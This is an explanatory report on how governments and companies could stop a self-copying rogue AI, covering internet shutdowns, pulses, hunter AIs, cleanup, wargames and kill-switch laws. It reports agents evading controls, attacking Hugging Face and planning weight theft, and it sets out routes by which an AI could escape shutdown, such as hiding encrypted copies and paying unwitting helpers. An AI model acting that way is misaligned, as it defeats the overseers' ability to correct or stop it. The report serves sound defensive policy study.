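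Most of the more recent evidence concerns the power grid. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2019) found that the digital relays that detect faults in the grid generally withstood the pulse itself but were vulnerable to surges in the cables attached to them. It concluded that a pulse could cause a regional blackout but not a nationwide grid failure. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (2019), a group of military and civilian experts, objected that EPRI's tests led to significantly lower failure rates for relays and that its scenarios placed the explosions where they would not produce the strongest fields. EPRI also tested only the transmission system, although such a pulse "would hit everything," as one of its experts says in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*.

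EPRI and the task force disagreed about how well the grid would survive an enemy attack. If EPRI is right, a pulse used against an AI might leave it with most of its power supply, but if the task force is right, the pulse would cut off hospitals, water pumps and telephones along with the AI. Vermeer argues that the attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to keep fighting it. A copy of the AI restored from a backup after the attack might face a population without electricity or working computers.

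The attack could also start a nuclear war. Other countries would detect American nuclear missiles and see their own infrastructure fail, which would look like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer warns that they might retaliate with nuclear weapons unless the United States had already convinced them of its intentions. Convincing them would take time, and if the AI could read the messages, it would learn of the attack in advance. He concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option.

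### Shutting down the internet

The internet consists of many thousands of networks, each run by a company, university, government or other organisation. They find routes to each other through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws these announcements, others have no route to it, even though its cables and computers still work.

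The United States could try to get the largest networks, called Tier 1 providers, to withdraw all their routes at once. Vermeer expects this to make nearly the entire internet unreachable. But nobody publishes a list of these providers, and most are probably based outside the United States. Monitoring systems might also treat the withdrawal as a fault and automatically reverse it. Even if the withdrawal worked, an AI that controlled enough machines might set up new routes through smaller and private networks.

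Governments have done something similar by cutting their own countries off from the internet. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt ordered its internet providers to disconnect, and about 3,500 routes disappeared almost simultaneously. The shutdown lasted five days and, according to the OECD, cost the country at least 90 million dollars, but the protests continued. One provider stayed online several days longer than the others, and some people dialed providers abroad over telephone lines. In November 2019, Iran took about a day to cut its international traffic to around 5% of normal, while much of its domestic network kept working.

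Both governments could give orders to every provider that mattered, which no government can do worldwide. The gaps they left would also matter more against an AI. A government can suppress most communication between protesters without cutting every connection, but an AI may need only one to send a copy abroad. A domestic network like Iran's would let copies inside the country keep working together.

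The domain name system (DNS) looks easier to control because it has a small centre of 13 root servers. These are the starting point for translating names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run them on nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the other three are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan.

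Shutting down the root servers would not stop the internet immediately, because many other servers keep copies of recent answers. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail after a day. But an AI could save the numerical addresses it needs beforehand, so it would not have to look up names. Most people can't do this, so the measure would probably hinder the responders more than the AI.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder for software to bypass. Networks exchange traffic at more than 1,500 internet exchange points, and over 99% of the traffic between continents travels through undersea cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect all these exchange points and cables in time. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could still disrupt most traffic, though satellites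 and private connections between companies would remain.

A partial disconnection would slow copying much more than it slowed communication. At one megabit per second, the weights of Qwen3.5-122B would take 11 days to send, but a message of 1,000 characters would take less than a hundredth of a second. Existing copies could therefore continue to coordinate, and new copies could still spread quickly within a data centre or a local network.

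Even a perfect shutdown of the internet would leave existing copies running. If all copying stopped, the 2% daily failure rate from the earlier example would eliminate 13% of copies in a week and 45% in a month. A population of a million would take nearly two years to fall to a single copy. Society could not go without the internet for nearly that long, because industrial control systems, banks, public safety and the military all rely on it.

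An internet shutdown would also stop copies that use a model hosted by a provider, but in an emergency the provider could stop them by refusing all users' requests, without disconnecting anyone from the internet.

### Sending AI against AI

Vermeer's third option has two versions. "Digital vermin", an idea he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power with pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would instead search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

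Either kind of program would need to break into computers without their owners' permission, and neither exists yet. Vermeer assumes the hacking ability would be available, because a world with such a rogue AI would already have AI systems that can break into computers at scale. But the rogue AI might fix the security flaws on the machines it had taken over, which would keep the programs out. The programs also couldn't reach a backup on a disconnected disk.

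In August 2003, an unknown author released a less ambitious version of the hunter, a worm called Welchia. It entered Windows computers through the same flaw as another worm, Blaster, then deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair for the flaw. Welchia was apparently meant to help the users of these computers, but its searches for more computers generated so much traffic that they disrupted many networks. It caused this serious disruption even though it was a simple program and Blaster could not adapt to it.

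Digital vermin would have to modify themselves to keep up with the rogue AI, and this could let them escape control. A modified copy might lose its kill switch, for example. Vermeer regards the switch as desirable but optional, partly because the rogue AI could find it and use it against the vermin. The copies that spread best would also not necessarily be the ones that harmed the rogue AI most, since they could take processing power from other computers, such as a hospital's.

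A hunter/killer AI is dangerous because it needs independence to work. If a person had to approve every break-in and deletion, the hunter would probably be too slow to catch an opponent without such limits. If it could act freely, its makers would have released a second AI system that spreads by itself and is hard to stop. Vermeer suspects that a hunter can't be both effective and under control. It would have an important advantage, though, because people could give it entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines.

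A hunter would also have to recognise its target. If the rogue AI ran on a popular open-weight model, the same files would be on many innocent people's computers, and deleting every copy would do a lot of unnecessary damage.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than his other two options, but calls them highly speculative. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with the paper but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check.

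### Using the options together

RAND's paper concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes preventing such a crisis all the more important. It also concludes that planning with other countries before a crisis could make local and national responses possible, and that these would probably do less damage than a global measure taken by one country. Ten months later, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that researchers still didn't know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

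Vermeer suggests combining the options, for example by sending AI tools first, then shutting down the internet to limit further spread, and keeping the electromagnetic pulse as an absolute last resort.

| Option | Could it buy time? | Could it remove every copy? | Effect on responders' own communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Yes, where it destroys hardware or cuts the power | Only if no shielded copy or backup survives | Severe, with power and telephones also at risk |
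| Withdrawing BGP routes | Yes, if nearly all large networks take part | No | Severe |
| Shutting down DNS | Little, if the AI has saved the addresses it needs | No | Grows over about a day |
| Disconnecting exchange points and cables | Yes, mainly by slowing large transfers | No | Severe between regions, less so within them |
| Digital vermin | Perhaps, by taking up processors | No | Could overload networks and computers |
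| Hunter/killer AI | Perhaps | Perhaps, but only on machines it can enter | Small if it works as intended |

Some of these options would interfere with each other. Hunters are the only option designed to remove copies from machines that nobody has identified, but they need the internet to reach those machines. If responders shut the internet down, each hunter could work only on the network it was already on. If they left it on, the rogue AI could keep copying itself to machines that the hunters had just cleaned. An electromagnetic pulse might destroy the data centres that gave the hunters their advantage.

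The best order therefore depends on how well the hunters work. If they remove copies faster than new ones appear, shutting down the internet would be counterproductive. If they don't, an early shutdown might save more machines, but responders would have to clean the infected ones another way.

They would also have to do this without many of their usual tools. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet for about six hours. The company's engineers lost many of the internal tools they would normally have used to fix the problem, and had to go to the data centres in person. A worldwide shutdown would leave every company in a similar position at once, including the telephone companies people would rely on to call for help. Responders would need radios, printed contact lists and copies of the necessary software before they disconnected anything.

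### Cleaning before reconnecting

If people reconnect infected machines after a shutdown, the AI can resume spreading. *Environments for killing AIs* (2013), an essay from the online forum LessWrong, describes how governments might try to prevent this. They would announce a time for everyone to switch off their computers, enforce it with police and power cuts, and hand out discs with software that removes the AI. Each computer would have to start from one of these discs before going back online.

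The essay estimates that this would take days even with excellent coordination, and argues that it would still fail. Hospitals have their own power supplies. Someone would reinstall a saved game from an infected memory stick, and others would refuse to take part because they thought it was a conspiracy. The slow cleanup of Conficker supports this prediction.

The AI could also prepare for the cleanup by storing copies of itself that would survive even if every computer in the world were reinstalled at the same moment. The essay describes it hiding encrypted copies in file-sharing networks, perhaps inside pirated software that users would be reluctant to delete or admit to having. It could also pay a person who knew nothing about the plan to keep some discs and run them on a certain date.

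Missing a small number of machines could undo most of the cleanup. If a million machines had copies and the cleanup reached 99.9% of them, 1,000 would still have copies. If each copy started a new one every ten days and 2% of copies failed each day, as in the earlier example, the number would return to a million about three months after reconnection.

Reconnecting in stages would reduce this danger. Responders could start with a few networks they had cleaned and checked, and add others only after inspecting them. They would also have to repair the flaws that let the AI in, or a single infected machine could reinfect the clean ones. Restoring files from backups would also require care, because a backup made after the AI arrived might contain it. These steps would prolong the shutdown for the networks reconnected last, and a hospital or bank might be unwilling to wait.

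*Environments for killing AIs* counts an AI as killed if it has lost so many resources that it is no longer a threat, which is a less demanding goal than removing every copy. The paper estimated in 2013 that only about a million local networks, such as those of offices and universities, had enough computing power to be of much use to such an AI. Organisations could monitor these networks for processors that unexpectedly became unavailable, and disconnect the affected machines. The AI might keep many poorly secured home computers, but its opponents would have far more computing power.

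This looks more achievable than a perfect cleanup, but the estimate is out of date now that a good home computer can run a model as capable as Qwen3.6-27B. This also requires permanently monitoring a large share of the world's computers. The essay assumes AI systems would do much of this work, and admits it has no answer for who would watch them.

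## Who detects, who decides and who may order a stop

In spring 2025, researchers at RAND began asking current and former US officials and policy analysts how they would advise the president after an unexplained cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of this exercise, called "Robot Insurgency". Fifty people took part, 17 of whom worked or had worked in government. They played the senior members of the National Security Council in two-hour sessions of 11 to 14 people.

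In the first turn, the players learned that someone had attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to recommend a response without knowing who was behind the attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and nobody knew their goals.

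The players' advice depended heavily on who or what they thought was behind the attack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help, so if the players guessed wrong in the first turn, they might have lost that help when they needed it in the second.

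They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Hugging Face did something similar on a small scale in July 2026, when it shut out an intruder it couldn't identify.

But the players doubted that the United States could carry out a large shutdown. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, or which companies would have to switch them off. In every run, they wanted to be able to shut down selected systems instead of everything. Some suggested building physical switches into machines, because a command sent over the network might not work on a compromised machine.

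They also wanted experts who could quickly capture and study a copy of the AI, and find out who owned it and whether the attack was an accident. Many noted that most people with these skills work for AI companies, so the government might have to rely on them. That would be awkward if the agents came from one of those companies.

The exercise shows what informed people ask for in a crisis, but not whether it would work. RAND told the players the answer after one week of game time, so the exercise didn't test what they would do if the evidence stayed ambiguous for months. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players may be able to attribute the attack quickly.

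### Four questions about any stop

Even when officials know what they are facing, somebody needs the power to act. Perez divides the problem into four questions:

- What can people interrupt, and what damage might the interruption do?
- Who may order it?
- What evidence is enough?
- Whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence?

An escalator is a simple case because anyone may press its red stop button, and it takes no expertise to see that someone is in danger. Yet in February 2026, at a station near Boston, people walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, although any of them had the authority to do so. He died ten days later. Stopping an escalator without good reason is also a mistake, because a sudden stop can injure riders.

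Deciding who may order a stop is especially hard with AI systems because the developer usually knows the most about a model. It designs the tests and interprets the results, but it also loses money if the model has to stop. Airlines depend on aircraft manufacturers in a similar way, but they employ their own engineers, and independent investigators examine accidents. A bank or hospital that uses an AI model generally can't inspect it, and regulators are only starting to learn how to do so.

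Some governments now require developers to report serious incidents. California allows them 15 days, and New York will allow 72 hours when its law takes effect in January 2027. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An agent that can copy itself within an hour could do so well before even the 24-hour deadline.

Perez points out that neither state's law gives the office that receives the report the power to interrupt a model, or ensures that the office has the expertise to judge the report. Both laws also exempt the reports from public-records rules, so another company dealing with the same agents might never learn what the developer told the state.

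Employees may know about a danger that their company hasn't reported. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. This protection could help the authorities learn of a danger sooner, but they would still need a way to act on it.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 incidents to develop a set of questions. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then answered these questions for the other 1,400 incidents without seeing each other's answers. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, which left 1,213. He settled disagreements between the models by rules he had set beforehand, and decided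 the hardest cases himself.

In 972 of the incidents, or about 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system. The table shows what stopped it in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
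| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Something like a kill switch therefore accounted for only 13% of the stops. More often, an institution stepped in. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day, after it began producing racist messages. In 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes.

Perez also asked whether a stop had been possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system with existing means but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 cases lacked the legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked the technology.

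This seems to suggest that better laws would help more than better switches, but the pattern is reversed for agents. In 35 incidents, an agent could have been stopped if the necessary technology or authority had been in place. Technology was missing in 30 of them and authority in only five. Perez's definition of an agent includes driverless cars and patrolling robots, which made up 23 of the 30. Only six involved software agents. The study therefore provides very little evidence about what it would take to stop a self-copying program on somebody else's server.

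The 80% figure also can't be used to estimate how often attempts to stop an AI system fail. Perez didn't count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop, so a two-second car crash almost always went down as unstopped. The database also contains only reported incidents, and an operator who stops an AI system before it does any damage is unlikely to report it.

The two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents. Because most incidents had no stop, Perez's statistics imply that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. They agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop had been possible. Perez also checked 24 of the harder cases in which both models gave the same answer, and changed the answer in five.

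The split between law and technology is less certain still, because Perez has no measure of how well the models agreed on it. The split also depends on a rule he adopted for deepfakes and similar content. He counted these as cases of missing authority because he judged that victims mainly lacked a legal remedy that worked across borders. Someone who thought the main problem was that platforms can't reliably detect such content would count many of these cases as technical failures.

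### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Claude Mythos 5, available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, was the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both Fable and Mythos for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended access for everyone.

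According to Perez, the government justified the order by citing a demonstrated method for getting around the safeguards. It didn't disclose a specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

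Outsiders can't easily tell who was right. The government never published the order, so most of what outsiders know about its wording comes from Anthropic, which opposed it. A narrow way around the safeguards could still be dangerous if it worked on the requests that mattered most. But if other models could do the same things, withdrawing these two would have made little difference to an attacker.

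The government and Anthropic restored access in stages. By 26 June, the government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise and block requests that used the method, and the government confirmed that it worked. Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The order shows that a government can stop a closed model quickly when one company controls it. It also cut off people who were using Mythos to protect computer systems. If Anthropic had verified its users' nationality in advance, it might have kept serving Americans, but only by collecting more information about everyone. Stopping a model for only some users requires systems that are built before an emergency.

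Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping an AI model, because they govern who may have a technology. They don't settle when a running system is dangerous enough to stop or what would make it safe to restart. But the Commerce Department had no law designed for stopping models. An executive order issued a week earlier addressed the risks of advanced AI but gave nobody the power to halt a model in use.

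That same month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The company objected but complied under a voluntary agreement. This kind of arrangement works as long as the company wants to stay on good terms with the government.

### What the laws provide

Perez found binding requirements about stopping in only seven of the forty laws, standards and company policies he examined. Four mainly concern services or their use. A California law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the labels on AI-generated content. The other three, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to AI systems in operation. The table compares them with two American proposals.

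| Law or bill | Who could stop the system | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | When that person judges it necessary | Adopted in 2024, start postponed |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | Developers, providers or users, at the request of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or health | In force |
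| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, Article 12 | Developers and providers, or state agencies that order them to act | After a serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security | After a loss of control or serious damage | With a House subcommittee in early October 2026 |
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Under conditions set out in its own safety plan | Vetoed in September 2024 |

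Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to include a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state, but it doesn't define a safe state. An EU amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

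The company also controls the button. No public authority can press it or order an overseer to press it. Authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn from the market or recalled, which can include disabling its use, but the company normally gets a chance to correct the problem first. The European Commission can also require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

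A company that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if the company has reason to think the system is dangerous. The company judges this largely from the provider's instructions, so it may not know about dangers the provider missed. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties, even if another company still runs the underlying model. The law may therefore make one company responsible for a system that only another can fully stop.

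South Korea's law comes closer to an emergency order from outside. A company that receives a request for an emergency shutdown must comply unless it has a good reason not to. But the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so a company that receives a request might not have one. The head of any central agency can make the request, and Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency because nobody is clearly in charge.

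Vietnam divides the responsibilities most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers have to fix, suspend or recall the system and inform the authorities, who can also order a suspension. A suspension order could do little about copies in another country, because the authorities would have to persuade foreign companies to help.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would amend the law that established the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. They would also have to preserve records after an incident, according to a summary from Lieu's office. The department could order any of these steps after a loss of control, or after unintended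 conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*.

The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of compute. A company that defied an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. Such penalties would give large developers a strong reason to obey, but they wouldn't help against downloaded copies of a small open-weight model like those in the Palisade test.

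Perez identifies other gaps. The orders would go to the developer, so they wouldn't reach a cloud company unknowingly hosting copies. The department could act only after an incident, although a loss of control might count as one before anybody was hurt. The bill also sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. In August, Lieu said that Congress needed to pass the bill in 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

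Perez would let the responsible agency send emergency orders to cloud companies, model hosts and the services that connect agents to their tools. Each order would name the activity it covered, give reasons and set conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short time unless the agency could show that it was still necessary. All the companies involved would agree on a plan before anyone used the system. This approach would work much better for self-copying agents, but the agency would still have to find the right companies in time, including any outside its jurisdiction.

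### Matching the response to the incident

Laws that allow only a complete shutdown leave officials with a difficult choice when they are unsure how serious an incident is. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three classes of response for catastrophic incidents, and the measures in each class depend on whether the AI is deliberately working against people.

| Class | If the AI is working against people | If the loss of control is accidental |
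|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor closely, isolate particular systems, use other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human approval of actions |
| 1 | Divide or shut down networks, cut off compute, coordinate with other countries | Emergency orders from regulators, divided national networks, limits on compute |
| 2 | Shut down critical infrastructure, such as power and factories | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

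An accident might involve many companies' agents competing for electricity or money faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for this, similar to the automatic halts in share trading when prices fall too sharply. They act without waiting for a decision and are easy to reset, because the problem should end once the agents can no longer react to each other. An AI that works against people may adapt to an automatic measure, so officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the danger was over.

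Gruetzemacher also distinguishes between containing an AI, so that it can't act freely, and removing the threat, which responders must do before lifting the restrictions.

Responders can use the table only if they know which column applies. The RAND players wanted to know this too but had no reliable way to find out. Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out detection and verification, so it applies only after someone has answered this question, which may be the hardest one. The July 2026 incident also falls somewhere between the two columns. The agents evaded controls on purpose, but mainly to do well on a test, and nobody had planned for them to work together.

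Distinguishing an accident from an attack matters less in Class 0, because isolating a suspicious system makes sense in either case. It matters more as the measures become more drastic. A circuit-breaker that resets after an hour would be a serious mistake against an AI that was waiting for the reset. Treating an accident as an attack could keep networks down for weeks after the problem had ended.

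Class 2 measures could themselves be catastrophic, since a long power cut would endanger people who depend on medical equipment. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and electricity so that a shutdown does less harm. Leaders would then be more willing to order one when necessary. They might also be more likely to order one by mistake, but the mistake would kill fewer people.

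### Stopping too late and stopping wrongly

A simple calculation shows how sure officials should be before they order a stop. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent if it is real, and W the cost of a stop if it is false. Stopping is worthwhile on average if p × H is greater than (1 − p) × W, or

p > W/(W + H)

Suppose a false alarm costs a model's users $1 million for every hour the model is unavailable, and stopping a real incident prevents $49 million in damage. A one-hour pause is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2%. A 19-day withdrawal, as in the Fable case, would cost $456 million if the alarm was false. If it prevented no more damage than the pause, officials would need to be more than 90% sure that the alarm was real.

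This is a good argument for pausing early and demanding better evidence to continue, but most pauses would turn out to be unnecessary. If every alarm had a 3% chance of being real, pausing would be justified on average, yet about 97 out of 100 alarms would be false. Staff might start to ignore the alarms, and customers might move to a company that pauses less often. A law that required all competitors to follow the same rule would give customers less reason to move.

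The formula leaves out the harm that a stop itself can do in a real incident. If an AI system controls part of a power grid, switching it off may cause a blackout whether or not the alarm is real. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that took this risk into account. The risk is greatest when an organisation has replaced its older systems and can no longer work without the AI.

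A competitor might also send in false reports to cause a stop, or a criminal might switch off a hospital's systems by forging an official order. Perez therefore wants companies to check, independently of the agent, who sent an order and whether that person has the authority to give it.

Companies need a way to challenge a mistaken order without delaying a necessary stop. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. The company would have to obey in the meantime. At one million dollars an hour, a mistaken order could cost 120 million dollars over those five days, and court review would come later. Perez's summary of the bill mentions no compensation for a company that turned out to be right.

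The calculation is much less helpful when the possible harm is very large. If a stop might prevent 100 billion dollars in damage, the formula would justify even the 19-day withdrawal at a probability of less than half a percent. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably, so an official who took the formula literally could justify stopping almost anything. A short first order would give independent experts time to examine the evidence before anyone decided on a longer one. They would need immediate access to the model and its records, which the developer controls.

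## Can outside intervention hold against a system that works against it?

The worms and botnets that defenders have contained did not plan for takedowns themselves, although their operators sometimes did. OpenAI's agents worked around obstacles in July 2026, but mainly to do well on a test. A more capable AI system might expect people to try to stop it and prepare for their attempts.

Pessimists think that outside intervention would then fail. Their argument has four premises:

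1. A capable system would foresee a shutdown and hide its plans to prevent one.
2. It would get away before anyone noticed.
3. It would spread to computers that nobody could or would switch off.
4. People who depended on it or sympathised with it would oppose a shutdown.

The first three come from *Can we just pull the plug?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The fourth is prominent in Oliver Sourbut's essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which he wrote after British foreign ministry officials asked him much the same question at a meeting. Sourbut lists six properties that make a system hard to unplug.

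| Property | Why it makes unplugging harder | One of Sourbut's examples | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Flash floods | Building cautiously; faster shutdown mechanisms, a little |
| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its power or its harmful aims | Coups | Tools for seeing how a model works inside |
| Robustness | No single failure stops it | The internet | Unclear |
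| Dependence | Stopping it would hurt people who rely on it | Large banks | Planning how to manage without it |
| Defence | It can fight back or deter an attempt | Armies | Better security around weapons, and fewer of them |
| Expansionism | It copies itself or grows | Invasive species | Protecting the resources it grows on |

Sourbut thinks that enough of any one property could make a system very hard to unplug. He treats an AI's motives as a separate question, and some of his examples have no motives at all. Engineers also make services robust so that they keep running when one machine loses power. An AI system could therefore be hard to stop even if the first premise were false.

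### Hiding a plan

A system with a long task will usually get further if nobody interrupts it, so whatever its goal is, it may have a reason to avoid being shut down. To act on that reason, it has to predict what people will do and hide its preparations from them.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they did significantly worse when a task required stealth, strategic judgement or a good model of an adversary. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete hard tasks, but outside artificial scenarios METR knew of none that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The most advanced models also worked through hard problems in ordinary language, which monitors can read.

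A system good at hiding would leave the same record, and as Sourbut points out, nobody can give general guarantees about a system just by watching its behaviour, without understanding how it works. But a system is unlikely to become good at hiding all at once, so people should catch its clumsier predecessors trying to hide.

*Can we just pull the plug?* claims that AI companies have already seen models plan to steal their own weights and found reasons to dismiss each case, for example that the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test too contrived. The OpenAI staff who let the test continue on 27 June made a similar mistake. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI shut down the experimental model and locked away its weights. But it had never meant to release that model, so stopping it cost little revenue. It is still unclear whether a company would do the same to its best-selling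 product.

### Getting away unnoticed

In May 2026, METR published its first *Frontier Risk Report*, on the most capable models in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

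The July incident roughly fits this finding. The agents attacked other computers for days before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening, but they could not keep going once the company treated it as an emergency. But an investigation has to look for the right thing. When OpenAI investigated an outage on 5 July, it erased the agents' message board without realising how important it was. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga similarly says of a kill switch launched in November that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

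METR's conclusion may already be out of date. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become "substantially more plausible in the coming months", and later evidence suggests that models have kept improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found in November that the abilities models need for AI research were also getting harder to measure. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *KI beschleunigt ihre eigene Entwicklung*, METR has found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did last year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

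Progress in AI research is only indirect evidence about an agent's ability to hide or survive a shutdown. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* doesn't settle the question either, because Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own report and call their review relatively lightweight. If poor stealth and judgement were the main limits on agents in the spring, better judgement alone could make a rogue deployment last longer, even without better hacking skills.

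The May finding also concerns companies stopping agents on computers the companies control, where they have the logs and can cut the power. It provides little evidence about stopping a copy that has left those computers.

### Spreading beyond reach

*Can we just pull the plug?* suggests that an escaped AI might take refuge in a rogue state's data centre, or run smaller, more efficient versions of itself on stolen computers.

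A state that sheltered an AI could still switch it off, at least at first. Other governments would have to persuade or force the state to do so, as they do with states that shelter criminals. They might succeed if they could show that the AI threatened its host too, but the host might value the AI as a weapon.

Smaller versions of a model can run in more places but are usually less capable. In the Palisade test, the agent that Claude Opus 4.6 installed succeeded at the same task less than a quarter as often as Opus did. The pessimistic argument depends on copies being both very capable and very widespread, which current hardware makes difficult. Combining the two should get easier as developers fit the abilities of large models into smaller ones.

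A large model also needs less specialised equipment than its size suggests. Its operator can split it across several servers, each of which does part of the calculation and passes the result to the next. If that result takes up 33 kilobytes per token (a word or part of a word), a connection of one gigabyte per second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. The processors might spend much of their time waiting, but the model would run. An outsider therefore can't assume that large models will stay in the few data centres with the fastest internal networks.

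### People who would keep it running

Sourbut expects human dependence on AI systems to get in the way of shutdowns sooner than resistance from the systems does. Some of that dependence will be economic, but he thinks emotional attachment may matter as much, and he sees large risks in letting people regard AI systems as friends or partners. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, which some users had described as a friend, and restored it for paying users within days, after many of them complained.

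GPT-4o was a lawful product, though, and its users would have had little reason to defend a copy on a hijacked server. Responders could usually remove such a copy without affecting the service people rely on. The premise is much stronger when the dangerous system is a popular product, or when responders can't stop a model's rogue users without cutting off everyone else.

A rogue copy may also need only a few human allies. Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) is a fictional scenario that branches from *AI 2027*, a widely read story about very fast AI progress. In Ånestrand's version, a cloud company notices suspicious customers renting large amounts of compute and realises they may be copies of a stolen American model. Reporting them would probably mean losing the weights without compensation, so the company or one of its employees copies the weights and sells access to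 them. Other cloud companies oppose identity checks because rogue AIs are good customers. Later, a few million people join several hundred thousand rogue AIs in a campaign for AI rights.

Although the campaign is speculative, the cloud company does have this incentive. Governments could weaken the incentive by paying companies that report suspicious customers and compensating them for lost business.

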